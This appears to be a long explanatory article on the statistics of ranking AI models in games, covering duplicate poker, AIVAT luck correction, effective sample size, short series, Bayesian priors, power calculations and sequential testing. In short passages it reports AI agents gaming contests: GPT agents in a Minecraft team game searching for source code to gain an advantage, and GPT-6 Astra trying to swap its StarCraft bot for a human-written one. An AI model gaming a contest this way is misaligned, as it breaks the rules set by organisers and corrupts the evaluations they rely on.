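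Such faults can be hard to recognise. In the same tables, Gemini 4 Carbon ranked first overall but last of 39 models at Dots and Boxes, a game in which players draw lines to complete squares. Its interval is too narrow for bad luck to be a likely explanation. The model also produced more than twice as much text per turn as any other model in that game. It might be bad at Dots and Boxes, or its long replies might have caused problems in the harness. The ratings alone can't show which explanation is right, but the records of the games could.

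### Mirrored games and duplicate poker

When luck comes from the deal, organisers can use each deal twice. The models play a pair of mirrored games, swapping sides for the second game but starting from the same cards or position. Poker players call this duplicate poker.

Suppose A has a pair of aces and B has a pair of kings. All the chips go into the pot, and A wins 100 big blinds. In the mirrored hand, B has the aces and A has the kings. If the betting goes the same way, B wins the 100 back, and the two hands add up to zero. If A instead folds the kings after losing 20, A finishes 80 ahead over the two hands. The difference came from how the models played, since each played both sides of the same deal.

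Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues used this format for Game Arena's poker. Each pair of models played 10,000 deals twice, for 20,000 hands in all. They played 100 deals in one episode, then the same 100 in another with the seats swapped. Each player began every hand with 100 big blinds. During an episode, both models could read the full history of its earlier hands, including the opponent's cards. The organisers wanted to see whether models could learn an opponent's habits and adapt.

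Mirroring doesn't remove all the luck, because play diverges. If a model folds early in one hand and calls in its mirror image, the later cards matter in only one of the two. These differences build up over an episode, because each model has seen different behaviour from its opponent and may respond differently to the same cards. Mirroring also doesn't remove the luck in the models' own random choices.

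The benefit depends on how strongly the two results offset each other. If r is the correlation between A's results in the two games, the variance of their average is (1 + r) times what it would be for two unrelated games. Good cards for A in one game mean good cards for B in the other, so r should be negative.

Plomecka and colleagues' results can be used to estimate r. When they kept mirrored games together in the bootstrap, the intervals for poker were 0.90 times as wide as when they treated the games as unrelated. Squaring 0.90 gives a variance ratio of 0.81, which implies that r is about −0.19. A mirrored pair therefore gives about as much information as 2.5 unrelated games. For bargaining, in which two models negotiate over how to divide a set of items, the intervals were 0.88 times as wide, so a mirrored pair gives about as much information as 2.6 unrelated games.

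This gain is useful because it requires no extra games, but it is smaller than one might expect from giving both sides identical cards. Part of the reason may be that Plomecka and colleagues record only who finished ahead in each episode. The gain could be different for a score based on chips won.

### Subtracting the luck

Another approach is to estimate how much luck each player had and subtract it from the result. The best-known method for poker is Burch and colleagues' AIVAT (action-informed value assessment tool).

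It needs a value function, which estimates how many chips a player can expect to win from any position. Whenever a card appears, the method compares the value of the position after that card with the average over all the cards that could have appeared. The difference is luck, so the method removes it:

adjusted result = actual result − Σ (value after the event − average value before it).

Suppose both players have put in all their chips with one card to come, and each has an even chance of winning 100 big blinds. The position is worth 0 to each player before the card, and +100 to one and −100 to the other after it. Subtracting this change from each player's result gives both an adjusted result of 0, whichever card appeared.

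The corrections average to zero over all possible cards, even if the value function is inaccurate. An inaccurate value function therefore removes less of the luck but doesn't favour either player.

AIVAT can treat a player's random choices in the same way. A good poker player decides partly at random which hands to bluff with, and may get lucky with the timing. Correcting for this requires the probability of the player choosing each action. With these probabilities, AIVAT also averages over the other cards the player could have held while taking the same actions.

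Much of the benefit depends on knowing a player's strategy. In the million-hand experiment, correcting for the cards alone reduced the standard deviation from 26 chips to 21, which cuts the number of hands needed for the same precision by about a third. Using one player's full strategy as well reduced the standard deviation to 8, which cuts the number of hands needed to a tenth.

The method therefore works well when a language model plays a program whose strategy the organisers know. Provost and colleagues had 14 models each play 5,000 hands against the researchers' own poker program. GPT-5.3, the best of them, lost 16 big blinds per 100 hands, plus or minus 3. The formula above would give a standard error of about 18 for 5,000 hands without adjustment. The unadjusted error in this contest would probably be larger, because the players had twice as many chips.

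Estimates of the saving vary. Provost and colleagues say that AIVAT gives the same precision with a tenth of the hands. *PokerSkill* (2026), which used the same benchmark to test a method for helping language models play poker, reports a roughly 30-fold reduction in variance. Li, Chen and Huang (2026), in *AV-AIVAT*, compared raw and adjusted results for 71,439 hands and found a median reduction of 54-fold across 15 agents. That is the most direct measurement, but the agents were using PokerSkill, and the reduction may be smaller for models that play worse.

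There is some evidence that AIVAT removes less of the chance when a player plays badly. In the benchmark of Provost and colleagues, the margin of error was 3 big blinds per 100 hands for GPT-5.3 but 26 for GPT-4, although both had played 5,000 hands. GPT-4 played badly, which may have produced unusually large pots as well as positions that the value function estimated inaccurately. In a much simpler poker game, Burch and colleagues found that AIVAT reduced the standard deviation by 99.8% when a strong program played itself, but by 75% when the same program played an opponent that called or raised at random.

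AIVAT is much less useful when two language models play each other. A model returns an action but not the exact probability of each action it could have chosen, so usually neither player's strategy is known. Kim and Sandholm (2026) point out in *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation* that AIVAT can then correct only for luck in the cards. Organisers could estimate the probabilities by asking a model for the same decision many times, but that would cost far more than playing extra hands.

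The value function also has to be independent of the hands it scores. To show why, Kim and Sandholm tuned value functions on 10,000 hands that the poker program Pluribus had played against professionals, then scored those same hands. With one function, every player appeared to win more than 200 big blinds per 100 hands, which is impossible because one player's winnings are another's losses. With others, they could make any player they chose appear to have won or lost, with overwhelming statistical significance either way.

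They advise fixing the value function before looking at the results. Li and colleagues allow it to improve during a match, as long as it scores each hand using only what it learned from earlier hands. Either rule stops analysts from choosing the function that makes their preferred agent win.

### What counts as one result

The standard error formulas so far assume that games are independent, but games are often correlated because they share a program, a deal or a remembered history. Treating correlated games as independent usually makes the result look more certain than it is.

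The unit of replication is what you have to repeat to get new evidence for a claim. It is the game if the claim is that one StarCraft bot beats another, and the bot if the claim is that one model writes better bots than another.

Let ρ be the correlation between the results of any two games in a group. If ρ is 0, the games are unrelated, and if it is 1, every game repeats the result of the first. The average of n games is then as precise as the average of

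n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent games. This number is called the effective sample size. Six games with a correlation of 0.5 are worth 6/3.5, or about 1.7 independent games. As n grows, the effective size approaches 1/ρ, so with a correlation of 0.5 even a million games are worth no more than two.

Small correlations matter too when groups are large. If the hands in a 100-hand poker episode had a correlation of just 0.01, the episode would give only about as much information as 50 independent hands. Hands in Game Arena's poker are probably somewhat correlated, because the models remember earlier hands. A model that misjudges its opponent early in an episode may repeat the mistake until the end.

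Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues handle this with a block bootstrap, which resamples whole episodes instead of single hands. Each resample of a pair's 20,000 hands consists of 200 complete episodes. This preserves any correlation within an episode, and the analyst doesn't need to know its size. If the hands are positively correlated, the intervals are wider than they would be with single hands.

Mirrored games are an exception to the rule that correlation reduces the evidence. Their results are negatively correlated, so the formula gives an effective sample size larger than the number of games. Treating them as independent makes the intervals too wide, which is a conservative error.

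Plomecka and colleagues do this for their published intervals, resampling games one at a time. To check the effect, they also resampled the two games of each mirrored pair together. The poker and bargaining intervals became narrower, as described above, but the average interval on the combined ten-game leaderboard was 13.8 points with both methods. The number of pairs of models they could separate rose only from 691 to 693 out of 741. The choice of method would matter more to someone interested only in poker.

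Resampling cannot show how much a result depends on something that every game in the tournament shares. All of a model's games normally use one harness and one wording of the instructions, so the sample size for each of those choices is one. Organisers would have to repeat part of the tournament with another reasonable harness to find out how much the ranking depends on the harness.

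## What can one match or a short series show?

Many of the results the public sees come from contests far smaller than Game Arena's. In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI's and Anthropic's models met in three short series that ended 6–3, 6–1 and 6–0. These results differ greatly as evidence, though all three look like clear wins.

### Team games in Minecraft and Mindustry

The 6–3 and 6–1 scores come from Y Combinator's *Agents in Games* (2026). Y Combinator, a start-up investor, ran the experiments with Olam Labs, which builds environments where many agents interact. They wanted to learn how large groups of agents organise themselves, so the scores were a by-product. For Minecraft, Y Combinator built a harness that lets agents observe the world, remember things, send messages, and write and run scripts.

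In Bed Wars, a Minecraft team game, each side guards a bed, and players who die can return only while their side's bed survives. Ten agents running OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol beat ten running Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 six games to three. According to a report on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, *50个AI代理在《我的世界》建文明* (2026), the GPT team was more aggressive and used more complex tactics, while the Claude team mostly defended.

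The score is harder to interpret because a fault in the tools left agents unable to break blocks. The GPT agents diagnosed the problem and told their teammates about workarounds, while some of the Claude agents concluded that the blocks were unbreakable and gave up. Players often have to break blocks to reach the other side's bed, so the fault could have decided games.

Whether that makes the result unfair depends on what you want to know. Someone choosing an agent for office work might count recovering from a broken tool as part of its ability, but someone comparing how well the models play Bed Wars would want the games replayed with working tools. A longer series with the same fault wouldn't help, because the fault would probably favour the same side again.

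Mindustry combines factory building with real-time strategy and tower defence. Each side had 50 agents, and the GPT team won six of the seven games. All the agents on a side win or lose together, so the 100 agents produced only seven results.

According to 凤凰网, the researchers attributed the GPT team's success to how its agents worked together. The GPT agents worked like a swarm, splitting tasks finely and messaging each other constantly. The Claude agents worked more as if they had a single leader, and reached agreement fairly democratically. The researchers concluded that the swarm style wins more reliably in games that need fast reactions. That may be true, but the scores can't establish it, because the teams also used different models. A proper test would use the same model for both teams and organise them differently.

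The GPT team's lead may also be partly due to a method that many organisers would forbid. ClawBeat's *50 AI agents tried to build a thriving Minecraft civilization* (2026), a summary of an article by the technology site ZDNet, states that the GPT agents looked for source code that would give them an advantage, and that the Claude agents did not exploit the games in this way.

### A sweep at Mortal Kombat II

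The 6–0 score comes from a video by Bears Gaming Den, in which Claude Opus 5.5 beat GPT-6.2 Astra at the fighting game Mortal Kombat II. However, the contest restarted after a dispute about the rules, and the two models had unequal preparation. They also played at low reasoning effort, which limits how much a model computes before it acts.

The result at the low setting may not hold at higher settings, because more computation might help one model more than the other or make both too slow for a fighting game.

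Unequal preparation is a more serious problem because it affects every game. Playing 60 games instead of six would measure the combined effect of model and preparation more precisely, but it wouldn't separate the two.

A restart can also matter if it gives one side a second chance. When two models are equally strong, each has a 1 in 64 chance of winning six games in a row. If one of them may start again after a failed first attempt, its chance of a sweep roughly doubles, to 3.1%.

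### Could equal models have produced these scores?

To test a score, one can assume that the two sides are equally strong and calculate how often a given side would do at least this well. If games are independent and can't be drawn, each is a coin flip, so the probability of winning six games out of six is (1/2)⁶, or 1.6%. Seven games have 128 possible sequences of results. The side wins exactly six games in seven of them and all seven games in one, so the probability of 6–1 or better is 8/128, or about 6%. For 6–3 or better in nine games, it is 130/512, or about 25%.

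These probabilities are one-sided, which is appropriate if someone named the likely winner beforehand. If nobody did, a big win for either side would have looked equally impressive, so the probability should be doubled.

| Score | One named side does this well | Either side does this well | Exact 95% interval for the winner's true win rate | The same interval as a rating lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
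| 6–3 | 25% | 51% | 30% to 93% | −148 to 437 |
| 6–1 | 6% | 13% | 42% to over 99% | −55 to 977 |
| 6–0 | 1.6% | 3% | 54% to 100% | 28 to no upper limit |

The Bed Wars score is therefore almost no evidence that one team was stronger, since two equal teams that play nine games will finish 6–3 or further apart about half the time. The Mindustry score is suggestive, but only the Mortal Kombat score meets the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance.

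All three series ended when one side reached six wins, so the organisers may have been playing first to six. That would not change the probabilities, because a side that reaches six wins before its opponent reaches four would have won at least six of the first nine games however any unplayed games turned out. The probabilities would be wrong, however, if someone watched the score and stopped the series when it looked good. They also assume that the series would have become public whatever the score.

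One could pool the Bed Wars and Mindustry results, since the same two models played both. The combined score is 12–4 to GPT-6.1 Sol. If the models were equal, GPT-6.1 Sol would do at least this well about 4% of the time. The pooled score is stronger evidence than either score alone, but it only supports the claim that GPT-6.1 Sol does better across these two games with these harnesses. Pooling also does not correct for the broken tool or the search for source code.

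The intervals in the table use the exact method because the usual formula gives a standard error of zero after six wins in six games, which would imply that the winner can never lose. The lower limit is the true win rate at which a result at least as good as the observed one would happen 2.5% of the time. For a sweep of six, solving p⁶ = 0.025 gives a lower limit of 54%. The upper limit is the true win rate at which a result at least as bad as the observed one would happen 2.5% of the time, except after a sweep, when it is 100%.

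A win rate of 54% corresponds to a lead of 28 rating points. Even if the Mortal Kombat contest had been completely fair, a 6–0 result would be compatible with two models so close that the loser would win 46 of every 100 games, and also with one model that would win every game.

### How likely is it that the winner is stronger?

The 1.6% figure is the chance of a sweep if the models are equal, not the chance that they are equal. Most readers want to know how likely it is that the winner is the stronger model. Answering that also requires an estimate, made without using the match result, of how likely that model was to be the stronger one.

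People usually express such a belief about a win rate p as a Beta distribution, Beta(a, b), whose height at each value of p is proportional to p^(a−1) × (1 − p)^(b−1). It is convenient because updating it takes only addition. After w wins and l losses, Beta(a, b) becomes Beta(a + w, b + l). The chance that the winner is stronger is the share of the new distribution above 50%.

The flat prior Beta(1, 1) treats every win rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely. After a 6–0 result, the distribution for the winner's win rate becomes Beta(7, 1). The probability that this rate is below 50% is (1/2)⁷, or 1 in 128, so the chance that the winner is stronger is about 99%. With the same prior, that chance is 96% after 6–1 and 83% after 6–3.

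But a flat prior treats a true win rate above 90% as just as likely as one between 45% and 55%. Someone who expects two leading models to be closely matched might use Beta(20, 20), which puts about 95% of its weight on win rates between 35% and 65%. After a 6–0 result, it becomes Beta(26, 20), and the chance that the winner is stronger is only about 81%. That chance is 77% after 6–1 and 67% after 6–3.

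The two priors differ even more on the size of the lead. After the sweep, the flat prior gives the winner a 7/8 (88%) chance of taking the next game, while the narrow prior gives 26/46 (57%). So a reader who thinks Opus 5.5 is probably better at Mortal Kombat II could still expect a rematch to be close.

Which prior is more reasonable depends on the game. Plomecka and colleagues' chess ratings were so widely spread that a prior concentrated near equality would poorly fit two models picked at random. Even in poker, where the ratings were much closer together, Beta(20, 20) would suit two models of similar rank better than a random pair. For a game that models have seldom played, there may be no good way to choose a prior, so it's best to report results under several. After a 6–0 result, an intermediate prior, Beta(5, 5), gives a 94% probability that the winner is the stronger player.

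A prior can also favour one agent. In October, *StarSkirmish Bench v0.2* (McPheeters, 2026) tested models at writing StarCraft bots. GPT-6 Astra came clearly first, and Opus 5.5 was in a three-way tie for third. Suppose someone took this as a reason to expect the newer GPT-6.2 Astra to beat Opus 5.5 in 60% of Mortal Kombat games, and gave that prior the same weight as Beta(20, 20). After Opus won 6–0, they would put the chance that Opus is stronger at only 38%.

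That would give too much weight to a different game and ignore how much the StarCraft ranking depended on the conditions. In the September edition, which ran every model in the same harness at high effort, McPheeters found GPT-6 Astra and Opus 5.5 effectively tied for first. The October edition used each developer's own harness and, for these two models, the maximum effort. Still, people who disagree about what a 6–0 score means may have started from different evidence.

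With enough games, the choice of prior matters little, but six games are too few. Murphy ranked 49 models using 999 seven-player games, so each model played about 143 games on average.

### When the same program plays every game

All of these figures assume that the games are independent, which they aren't if a model writes one program and uses it for the whole series. Agents in Y Combinator's Minecraft harness can write scripts, for example, so a team could keep a good script and reuse it in later games. A model preparing for a fighting game could likewise settle on one program or set of instructions and use it six times.

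Suppose two models write equally good programs on average. Any particular pair of programs will still be unequal, and the same program will have the advantage in every game. This makes sweeps much more common, even though neither model is better.

The size of the effect depends on how unequal the programs tend to be. If the win rate p for a pair of programs follows a Beta(a, a) distribution, the correlation between any two of their games is 1/(2a + 1). The chance that a given program wins all six games is the average of p⁶ over that distribution. With a = 2, the correlation is 0.2 and the chance is 1/12, or about 8%. The table gives the one-sided probabilities for all three scores.

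| Score | Independent games | Correlation 0.2 | Correlation 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6–3 | 25% | 36% | 43% |
| 6–1 | 6% | 18% | 32% |
| 6–0 | 1.6% | 8% | 23% |

At a correlation of 0.5, one side or the other would win 6–0 almost half the time even if the models were equal. This fits the earlier calculation that six such games have an effective sample size of only 1.7.

Readers can't tell from the score which column applies, but they may be able to tell from a description of the set-up, if it covers whether either side carried a program, notes or a plan from one game to the next. If either side did, the result is still good evidence about those two programs, but comparing the models would take several fresh starts from each, as in McPheeters' benchmark.

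### Knockouts and the tournaments behind them

A knockout is a set of short matches, so it has the same weaknesses. *Kaggle Game Arena AI Exhibition Tournament*, the event page on Take Take Take, an app for following chess, gives the rules of the August 2025 chess knockout. Eight models played matches of up to four games, and the first to reach 2.5 points in each match advanced. OpenAI's o3 beat Grok 4 in the final.

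Seven matches of at most four games each make at most 28 games. For the full leaderboard, Google planned more than a hundred games between every pair of models. Eight models form 28 pairs, so they would play more than 2,800 games.

Suppose one model is rated 100 points above each of the other seven, which gives it a 64% chance of winning each game. Assume also that there are no draws and that one extra game settles a 2–2 tie. The model then wins a four-game match about 75% of the time. To win the knockout it has to win three matches in a row, which it does only about 42% of the time. In a round robin with 100 games per pair, it would finish first almost every time.

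If all eight models were equal, each would have a one in eight (12.5%) chance of winning the knockout. A model that is 100 points better than the others is therefore about 3.4 times as likely to win as one that is equal to them. So o3's win is weak evidence that it is better than the others. The scores of its individual games would add more evidence.

Finishing second shows even less about a model's strength. In a random draw, the second-best of eight models has a 3 in 7 chance of landing in the same half as the best one, and would then have to beat it to reach the final. Grok 4's appearance in the final is therefore weak evidence that it was the second-best player.

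Google DeepMind had the leaderboard for the February 2026 poker event before the knockout began. Kelly (2026) explains in *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* that the top eight models qualified for a three-day bracket and that the full leaderboard would be published after the final. The organisers therefore had a much larger sample than the bracket could supply.

GPT-5.2 won the full round robin, gaining 47 big blinds per 100 hands, but a bracket could easily have produced a different champion. If each match lasted 1,000 hands and luck had the typical size described earlier, a player with that advantage would win about 87% of its matches and about two-thirds of brackets. GPT-5.2's actual chances would be lower, because its 47 big blinds include winnings from the two weakest models, which didn't qualify for the bracket. A player with the same advantage would almost never finish behind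 over the 20,000 hands that each pair played in the round robin.

Kelly also announced an exhibition chess match between Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, which already held the top two places on the chess leaderboard. This is a sensible use of a short match, since the ranking doesn't depend on it.

### What a single run can establish

One success is enough to prove that AI agents can do something, even if later attempts fail. *Four AI Agents Have Slain Minecraft's Ender Dragon* (Hawking, 2026) reports that four agents running Google's Gemini 4 Argon defeated the dragon that is Minecraft's final opponent. They took just over a day of play, wrote 2,783 JavaScript programs and used about $520 worth of model output. The researchers believe this was the first time AI agents had completed the game on their own from start to finish.

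One success shows little about how reliably they can do it. By the exact method above, one success in one attempt is compatible with any success rate from 2.5% to 100%. A single failure shows even less about what is possible, since it might come from bad luck or a broken tool, as with the unbreakable blocks in Bed Wars.

A match can also reveal a kind of failure that nobody had thought to test for. Kicevski (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra Tried to Replace Its StarCraft Bot With a Human-Written Rival*, reports that the model did this on 2 October 2026 while struggling in a three-way contest. Organisers need to see this only once to know that they should guard against it. McPheeters' benchmark could not have revealed it, despite its thousands of games, because the models there take no further part in the contest after their hour of writing.

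The incident doesn't show why the model cheated or how often it would do so again. The frustration in Kotzer's (2026) headline, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra Gets Frustrated Losing At StarCraft And Decides To Cheat*, is a guess about the model's inner state. A simpler explanation is that the model was trying to win by any available means, which would give it good reason to switch to a human-written bot whether or not it was frustrated. The best human-written bots are much stronger than anything the models write. In the October benchmark, McPheeters found that GPT-6 Astra's bots won only 7% of their games against three of them.

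Single runs are also useful for studying how agents behave, because the records can be very detailed. Besides the team games, Y Combinator put 50 GPT-6.1 Sol agents in one Minecraft world for three hours and told them to build a thriving civilisation. The agents sent about 5,900 messages and set up a system of rations, permits and appointed officials. 凤凰网 reports that four of them spent 11 minutes discussing who should be in charge of fertilising a wheat field. After 22 deaths on the first night, the agents became steadily more cautious and spent later nights huddled in shelters, although they lost only the equipment they were carrying when they died.

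Behaviour in one setting is a poor guide to a model's general character. GPT-6.1 Sol seemed timid in the colony, but its team was the more aggressive side in Bed Wars. The goal, the opponents and the early deaths may all have affected how the agents played. The 50 agents also don't count as 50 separate observations, because they shared one world and one set of plans. A second colony might have had a quieter first night and developed differently.

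Finally, a short series can reveal a very large gap. In *A Robot is Sprinting Towards You*, Liang (2026) had eleven models play 30 games of battle royale, in which the last survivor wins. Grok 4.1 Fast won 13 of them (43%). If the models had been equally strong, each would have won two or three games on average, and the chance of any model winning 13 or more would have been less than 1 in 100,000, assuming independent games. The exact confidence interval for Grok's win rate is wide, from about 25% to 63%, but even the lower end is nearly three times an equal share.

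The bottom of the same table is much less informative. Three models never won, but Grok's wins left only 17 games for the other ten models to win. If those ten had been equally good, one or two of them would typically have won nothing, and three would not have been surprising.

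## How many games are needed before a lead is real?

Thirty games can reveal a very large gap in strength, but the leading models are often close. Before a match starts, organisers can calculate roughly how many games they need to detect a lead of a given size.

### The calculation for two models

Suppose models A and B play n games without draws. If they were equally strong, A's share of wins would have a standard error of 0.5/√n. At the usual 5% level, A's lead is significant if its share is more than 1.96 standard errors above 50%.

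A model that really is better can miss this threshold through bad luck. The chance that a real lead of a given size will reach it is the power of the test, and researchers often aim for 80%. A score has about an 80% chance of landing above a point 0.84 standard errors below its average. The true win rate therefore has to be 1.96 + 0.84 standard errors above 50%:

p − 0.5 = (1.96 + 0.84) × 0.5/√n.

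Solving for n gives

n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.25/(p − 0.5)².

The last column of the table uses a cost of about $8.26 in model fees per game, the average for chess games in the tournament that Plomecka and colleagues ran.

| True lead (rating points) | Expected score | Games needed | Cost in chess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 76.0% | 29 | $240 |
| 100 | 64.0% | 100 | $830 |
| 50 | 57.1% | 380 | $3,100 |
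| 25 | 53.6% | 1,500 | $12,000 |
| 10 | 51.4% | 9,500 | $78,000 |

A lead half as large takes roughly four times as many games to confirm, so small leads quickly become too expensive to confirm. A 100-hand game of poker costs about four times as much as a game of chess, so confirming a 10-point lead in poker would cost over $300,000.

With 40 games per pair, as in Game Arena's chess, a direct match has at least an 80% chance of showing a statistically significant difference only if the true lead is about 165 points or more. If the true lead is 100 points, the chance is about 40%.

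Short matches also exaggerate the leads they do detect. In 40 games without draws, a model needs at least 27 wins for a significant result, and 27 wins imply a lead of 127 points. A model with a true lead of 50 points can therefore reach significance only if its measured lead is at least 127 points.

Some leaderboards use far fewer games than this. RTS Arena's *About Elo Ratings* advises people entering a language model in its real-time strategy contest to play 22 games, two against each of 11 built-in bots, and says this is usually enough to place the model accurately. Even if the bots' ratings were exactly right, a mid-table model's rating would have a margin of error of about 160 points either way after 22 games. So 22 games are enough to tell a strong model from a weak one, but not to rank two similar ones.

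### Draws

Draws make scores vary less. For two closely matched models that draw a share d of their games, the variance of one result is about (1 − d)/4 instead of 1/4. If half the games are draws, a 50-point lead takes about 190 games to detect instead of 380.

But draws also hide differences in skill. Suppose A wins 57.1% of the games that have a winner, and half of all games are draws. A's overall score is then only 53.6%, a lead of 25 rating points. Detecting it takes about 760 games, twice as many as without draws. So draws reduce the number of games needed to detect a given lead, but they can also make the lead smaller.

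### Games against shared opponents

Results against shared opponents add to the direct evidence about A and B. If A and B each play n games against C, the difference between their scores has twice the variance of a single n-game score. When all three are about equally strong, these 2n games therefore give about as much information as n/2 direct games between A and B.

In a pool of N models of similar strength, A and B have N − 2 shared opponents. The total evidence about the pair is therefore worth

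n + (N − 2) × n/2 = nN/2

direct games. With ten models and 40 games per pair, that is 200 games, enough to detect a lead of about 70 points instead of 165. The gain is smaller when strengths vary widely, because lopsided games carry less information.

Someone who doubts that results against other models reliably predict how A will do against B can use only the games between A and B, but will need to play many more of them.

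### Stopping while ahead

The calculation also assumes that the organisers fix the number of games in advance. If they instead stop when one side is ahead, they will mistake a chance lead for a real one far too often.

Suppose two equal models play 100 games without draws. They have about a 37% chance of finishing at least ten wins apart, but about a 63% chance that one of them leads by ten wins at some point. An organiser who is free to stop at that point can therefore report a ten-win lead much more often than one who always plays all 100 games.

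Testing for significance repeatedly during a match makes a false positive more likely. A single test at the 5% level wrongly finds a difference between equal models 5% of the time. If an organiser tests at five evenly spaced points and stops at the first significant result, the rate rises to about 14%. With ten tests it is about 19%, and with no limit on the number of games it approaches 100%. Each test is another chance for a lucky run to look significant, and stopping there means later games can't correct the mistake.

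It can make sense to stop early. If one model has won the first 40 games, playing hundreds more would be wasteful. But the stopping rule has to account for the repeated checks.

### The sequential probability ratio test

The statistician Abraham Wald developed such a rule in the 1940s for quality control in manufacturing. Chess programmers now use it to decide whether a change makes a program stronger. The rule compares two hypotheses after every game and stops the test when the results favour one strongly enough.

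For a match without draws, it works like this:

1. Choose two hypotheses about A's lead over B. Here, H0 is that the models are equal, so A wins 50% of games, and H1 is that A leads by 100 points, so A wins 64%.
2. Choose the acceptable error rates. α is the chance of accepting H1 when H0 is true, and β is the chance of accepting H0 when H1 is true. Both are usually 5%.
3. Calculate the two stopping bounds, ln(β/(1 − α)) and ln((1 − β)/α). With 5% error rates, these are −2.94 and 2.94.
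4. Start a running total at zero. After each game, add the logarithm of the result's probability under H1 divided by its probability under H0. A win for A adds ln(0.64/0.50), or about 0.247. A loss adds ln(0.36/0.50), or about −0.329.
5. Accept H1 if the total rises above 2.94, accept H0 if it falls below −2.94, and otherwise play another game.

The total is the log-likelihood ratio (LLR). Twelve straight wins take it to 2.96, so the test stops and accepts H1. Nine straight losses take it to −2.96, so the test accepts H0.

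An LLR of 2.94 means that the results are 19 times as probable under H1 as under H0. If the models are equal, the chance that the ratio ever reaches 19 is at most 1 in 19, however long they play, so the organiser can check after every game without raising the error rate much above 5%.

In this example, the test takes about 70 games on average if either hypothesis is exactly true. A fixed-length match with the same two error rates would take about 138. The sequential test is slowest when the true lead is halfway between the hypotheses, at 50 points. It then takes about 110 games on average, and some runs take much longer.

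Draws add a third term to the total. Debian's *SPRT.cpp*, the source code of one implementation, calculates

LLR = W × ln(w₁/w₀) + L × ln(l₁/l₀) + D × ln(d₁/d₀),

where W, L and D are the numbers of wins, losses and draws so far, and the small letters are the probabilities of each result under H1 and H0. The code estimates how common draws are from the games themselves.

### How Stockfish's developers use it

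Stockfish's developers look for improvements of only one or two rating points. They test proposed changes on Fishtest, which spreads the games over many computers. Stockfish's *Creating my first test* describes two stages of testing. The changed program first plays the current one in fast games, with 10 seconds per side plus a tenth of a second per move. If it passes, it takes a second test with six times as much time. A change that makes no difference has at most about a 1 in 400 chance of passing both.

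Chess Programming Wiki's *Sequential Probability Ratio Test* lists the usual hypotheses. Stockfish's fast test compares a gain of 0 points with a gain of 2, and its slow test compares 0.5 with 2.5. Developers of weaker programs use wider gaps, such as 0 and 10, because they can still find large improvements.

Testing for such narrow gaps takes an enormous number of games. In *SPRT and narrowing of (elo1 - elo0) difference*, a thread on the chess programming forum TalkChess, Michel shows that the expected length of a test is inversely proportional to the square of the gap between the hypotheses. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260228-1058* (2026) records a fairly typical success, in which it took 89,472 games to confirm a lead of about 1.5 Elo points. The new version won 23,291 games, lost 22,895 and drew 43,286 before the LLR reached 2.94.

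The developers need fewer games because they treat each pair of games as one result. As Stockfish's *Fishtest Mathematics* explains, a pair has five possible scores, from two losses to two wins. In the test just described, the variance of the pair scores was only about half what it would have been for unrelated games, so treating the games as unrelated would have required about twice as many. The developers also set their hypotheses in "normalized Elo", which measures a lead relative to how much the results vary. This keeps the expected length of a test the same whether draws are common or rare.

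The meaning of a pass depends on the hypotheses. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260208-1422* (2026) includes a test of a simplified formula in which the new version passed after 517,472 games, despite losing 304 more than it won. The hypotheses were a loss of 1.75 points and a gain of 0.25, because the developers were willing to accept simpler code as long as it didn't make the program noticeably weaker.

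A pass also applies only to the conditions tested. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20251101-1002* (2025) includes a change that passed the fast test after 134,144 games and then failed the slow one after 75,360. The first result may have been luck, or the change may have helped only in fast games.

### Choosing bounds for language models

Language models cost too much to run for tests this long, and the leads that matter are usually larger. An organiser might reasonably test a lead of 0 against a lead of 100 points. Hypotheses closer together would waste games if the gap turned out to be large. In *sprt and margin of error*, Kaufman complained that a test had kept running long after ordinary error margins showed that one program was far stronger. With no draws, a 200-point lead would take about 990 games to confirm using hypotheses of 0 and 2 points, but only about 27 using 0 and 100.

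The test chooses between two hypotheses but doesn't measure the size of the lead. A series that stops as soon as the winner is far enough ahead tends to exaggerate the lead, for the same reason that a short match does. An accurate rating requires either an estimation method that accounts for early stopping or a separate match of fixed length. Next Chess Move runs fixed-length matches, playing each development version of Stockfish 20,000 times against an older version.

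Readers need to know the stopping rule to judge the result. *How to use the sprtt package?*, a guide to software for sequential tests, recommends reporting the error rates, the hypothesis about the size of the effect, the sample size at the first check and at the end, and the final likelihood ratio. If organisers report only that they stopped at 14–6, readers can't tell whether they would have continued at 11–9.

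### Scheduling a whole tournament

Tournament organisers can also reduce the number of games needed by scheduling fewer between agents whose order is already clear and more between agents that are closely matched, as Plomecka and colleagues did. Their scheduler runs about every four minutes for each type of game.

The scheduler starts with a target, T, for each ordering of each pair, so that A against B with A moving first has one target and the reverse has another. T is 20 games for most types of game, 40 for Four in a Row and bargaining, and 100 for poker. On each run, the scheduler fits a Bradley–Terry model to the completed games and calculates its confidence in the order of the two models:

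q = Φ(|d|/√V).

Here d is the difference between the two fitted strengths, V is the variance of that difference, and Φ converts a number of standard errors into a probability using the normal distribution. The value of q is 0.5 when two models have equal fitted strengths and 0.95 when one leads by 1.64 standard errors.

The scheduler then reduces the target by a cubic rule:

T_eff = (1 − x³) × T, rounded down, where x = 20 × (q − 0.95), limited to the range from 0 to 1.

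Suppose q is 0.98 and T is 100. Then x is 20 × 0.03 = 0.6, and x³ is 0.216. The scheduler keeps 78.4% of the target, which rounds down to 78 games. If it has already scheduled 60, it requests 18 more.

| Confidence q | Target when T = 100 |
|---|---|
| 0.95 or less | 100 |
| 0.96 | 99 |
| 0.97 | 93 |
| 0.98 | 78 |
| 0.99 | 48 |
| 1.00 | 0 |

Because of the cube, the target falls slowly at first and then quickly. In the earlier example with three models, A led B by 65 points with a standard error of 68, so q would be about 0.83 and the pair would keep its full target. A led C by 249 points, so q would be above 0.999 and the scheduler would request no more games between them. It can request more later if new results lower q.

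This rule checks the results repeatedly, so it carries some of the risk of stopping while ahead. Plomecka and colleagues describe q as a scheduling signal, not a calibrated probability. In their simulations, the scheduler had the wrong order for only 0.13% of the pairs whose q was above 0.95. But most of those pairs were probably far apart and easy to order, so the error rate for close pairs could be much higher.

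### What the scheduler saved

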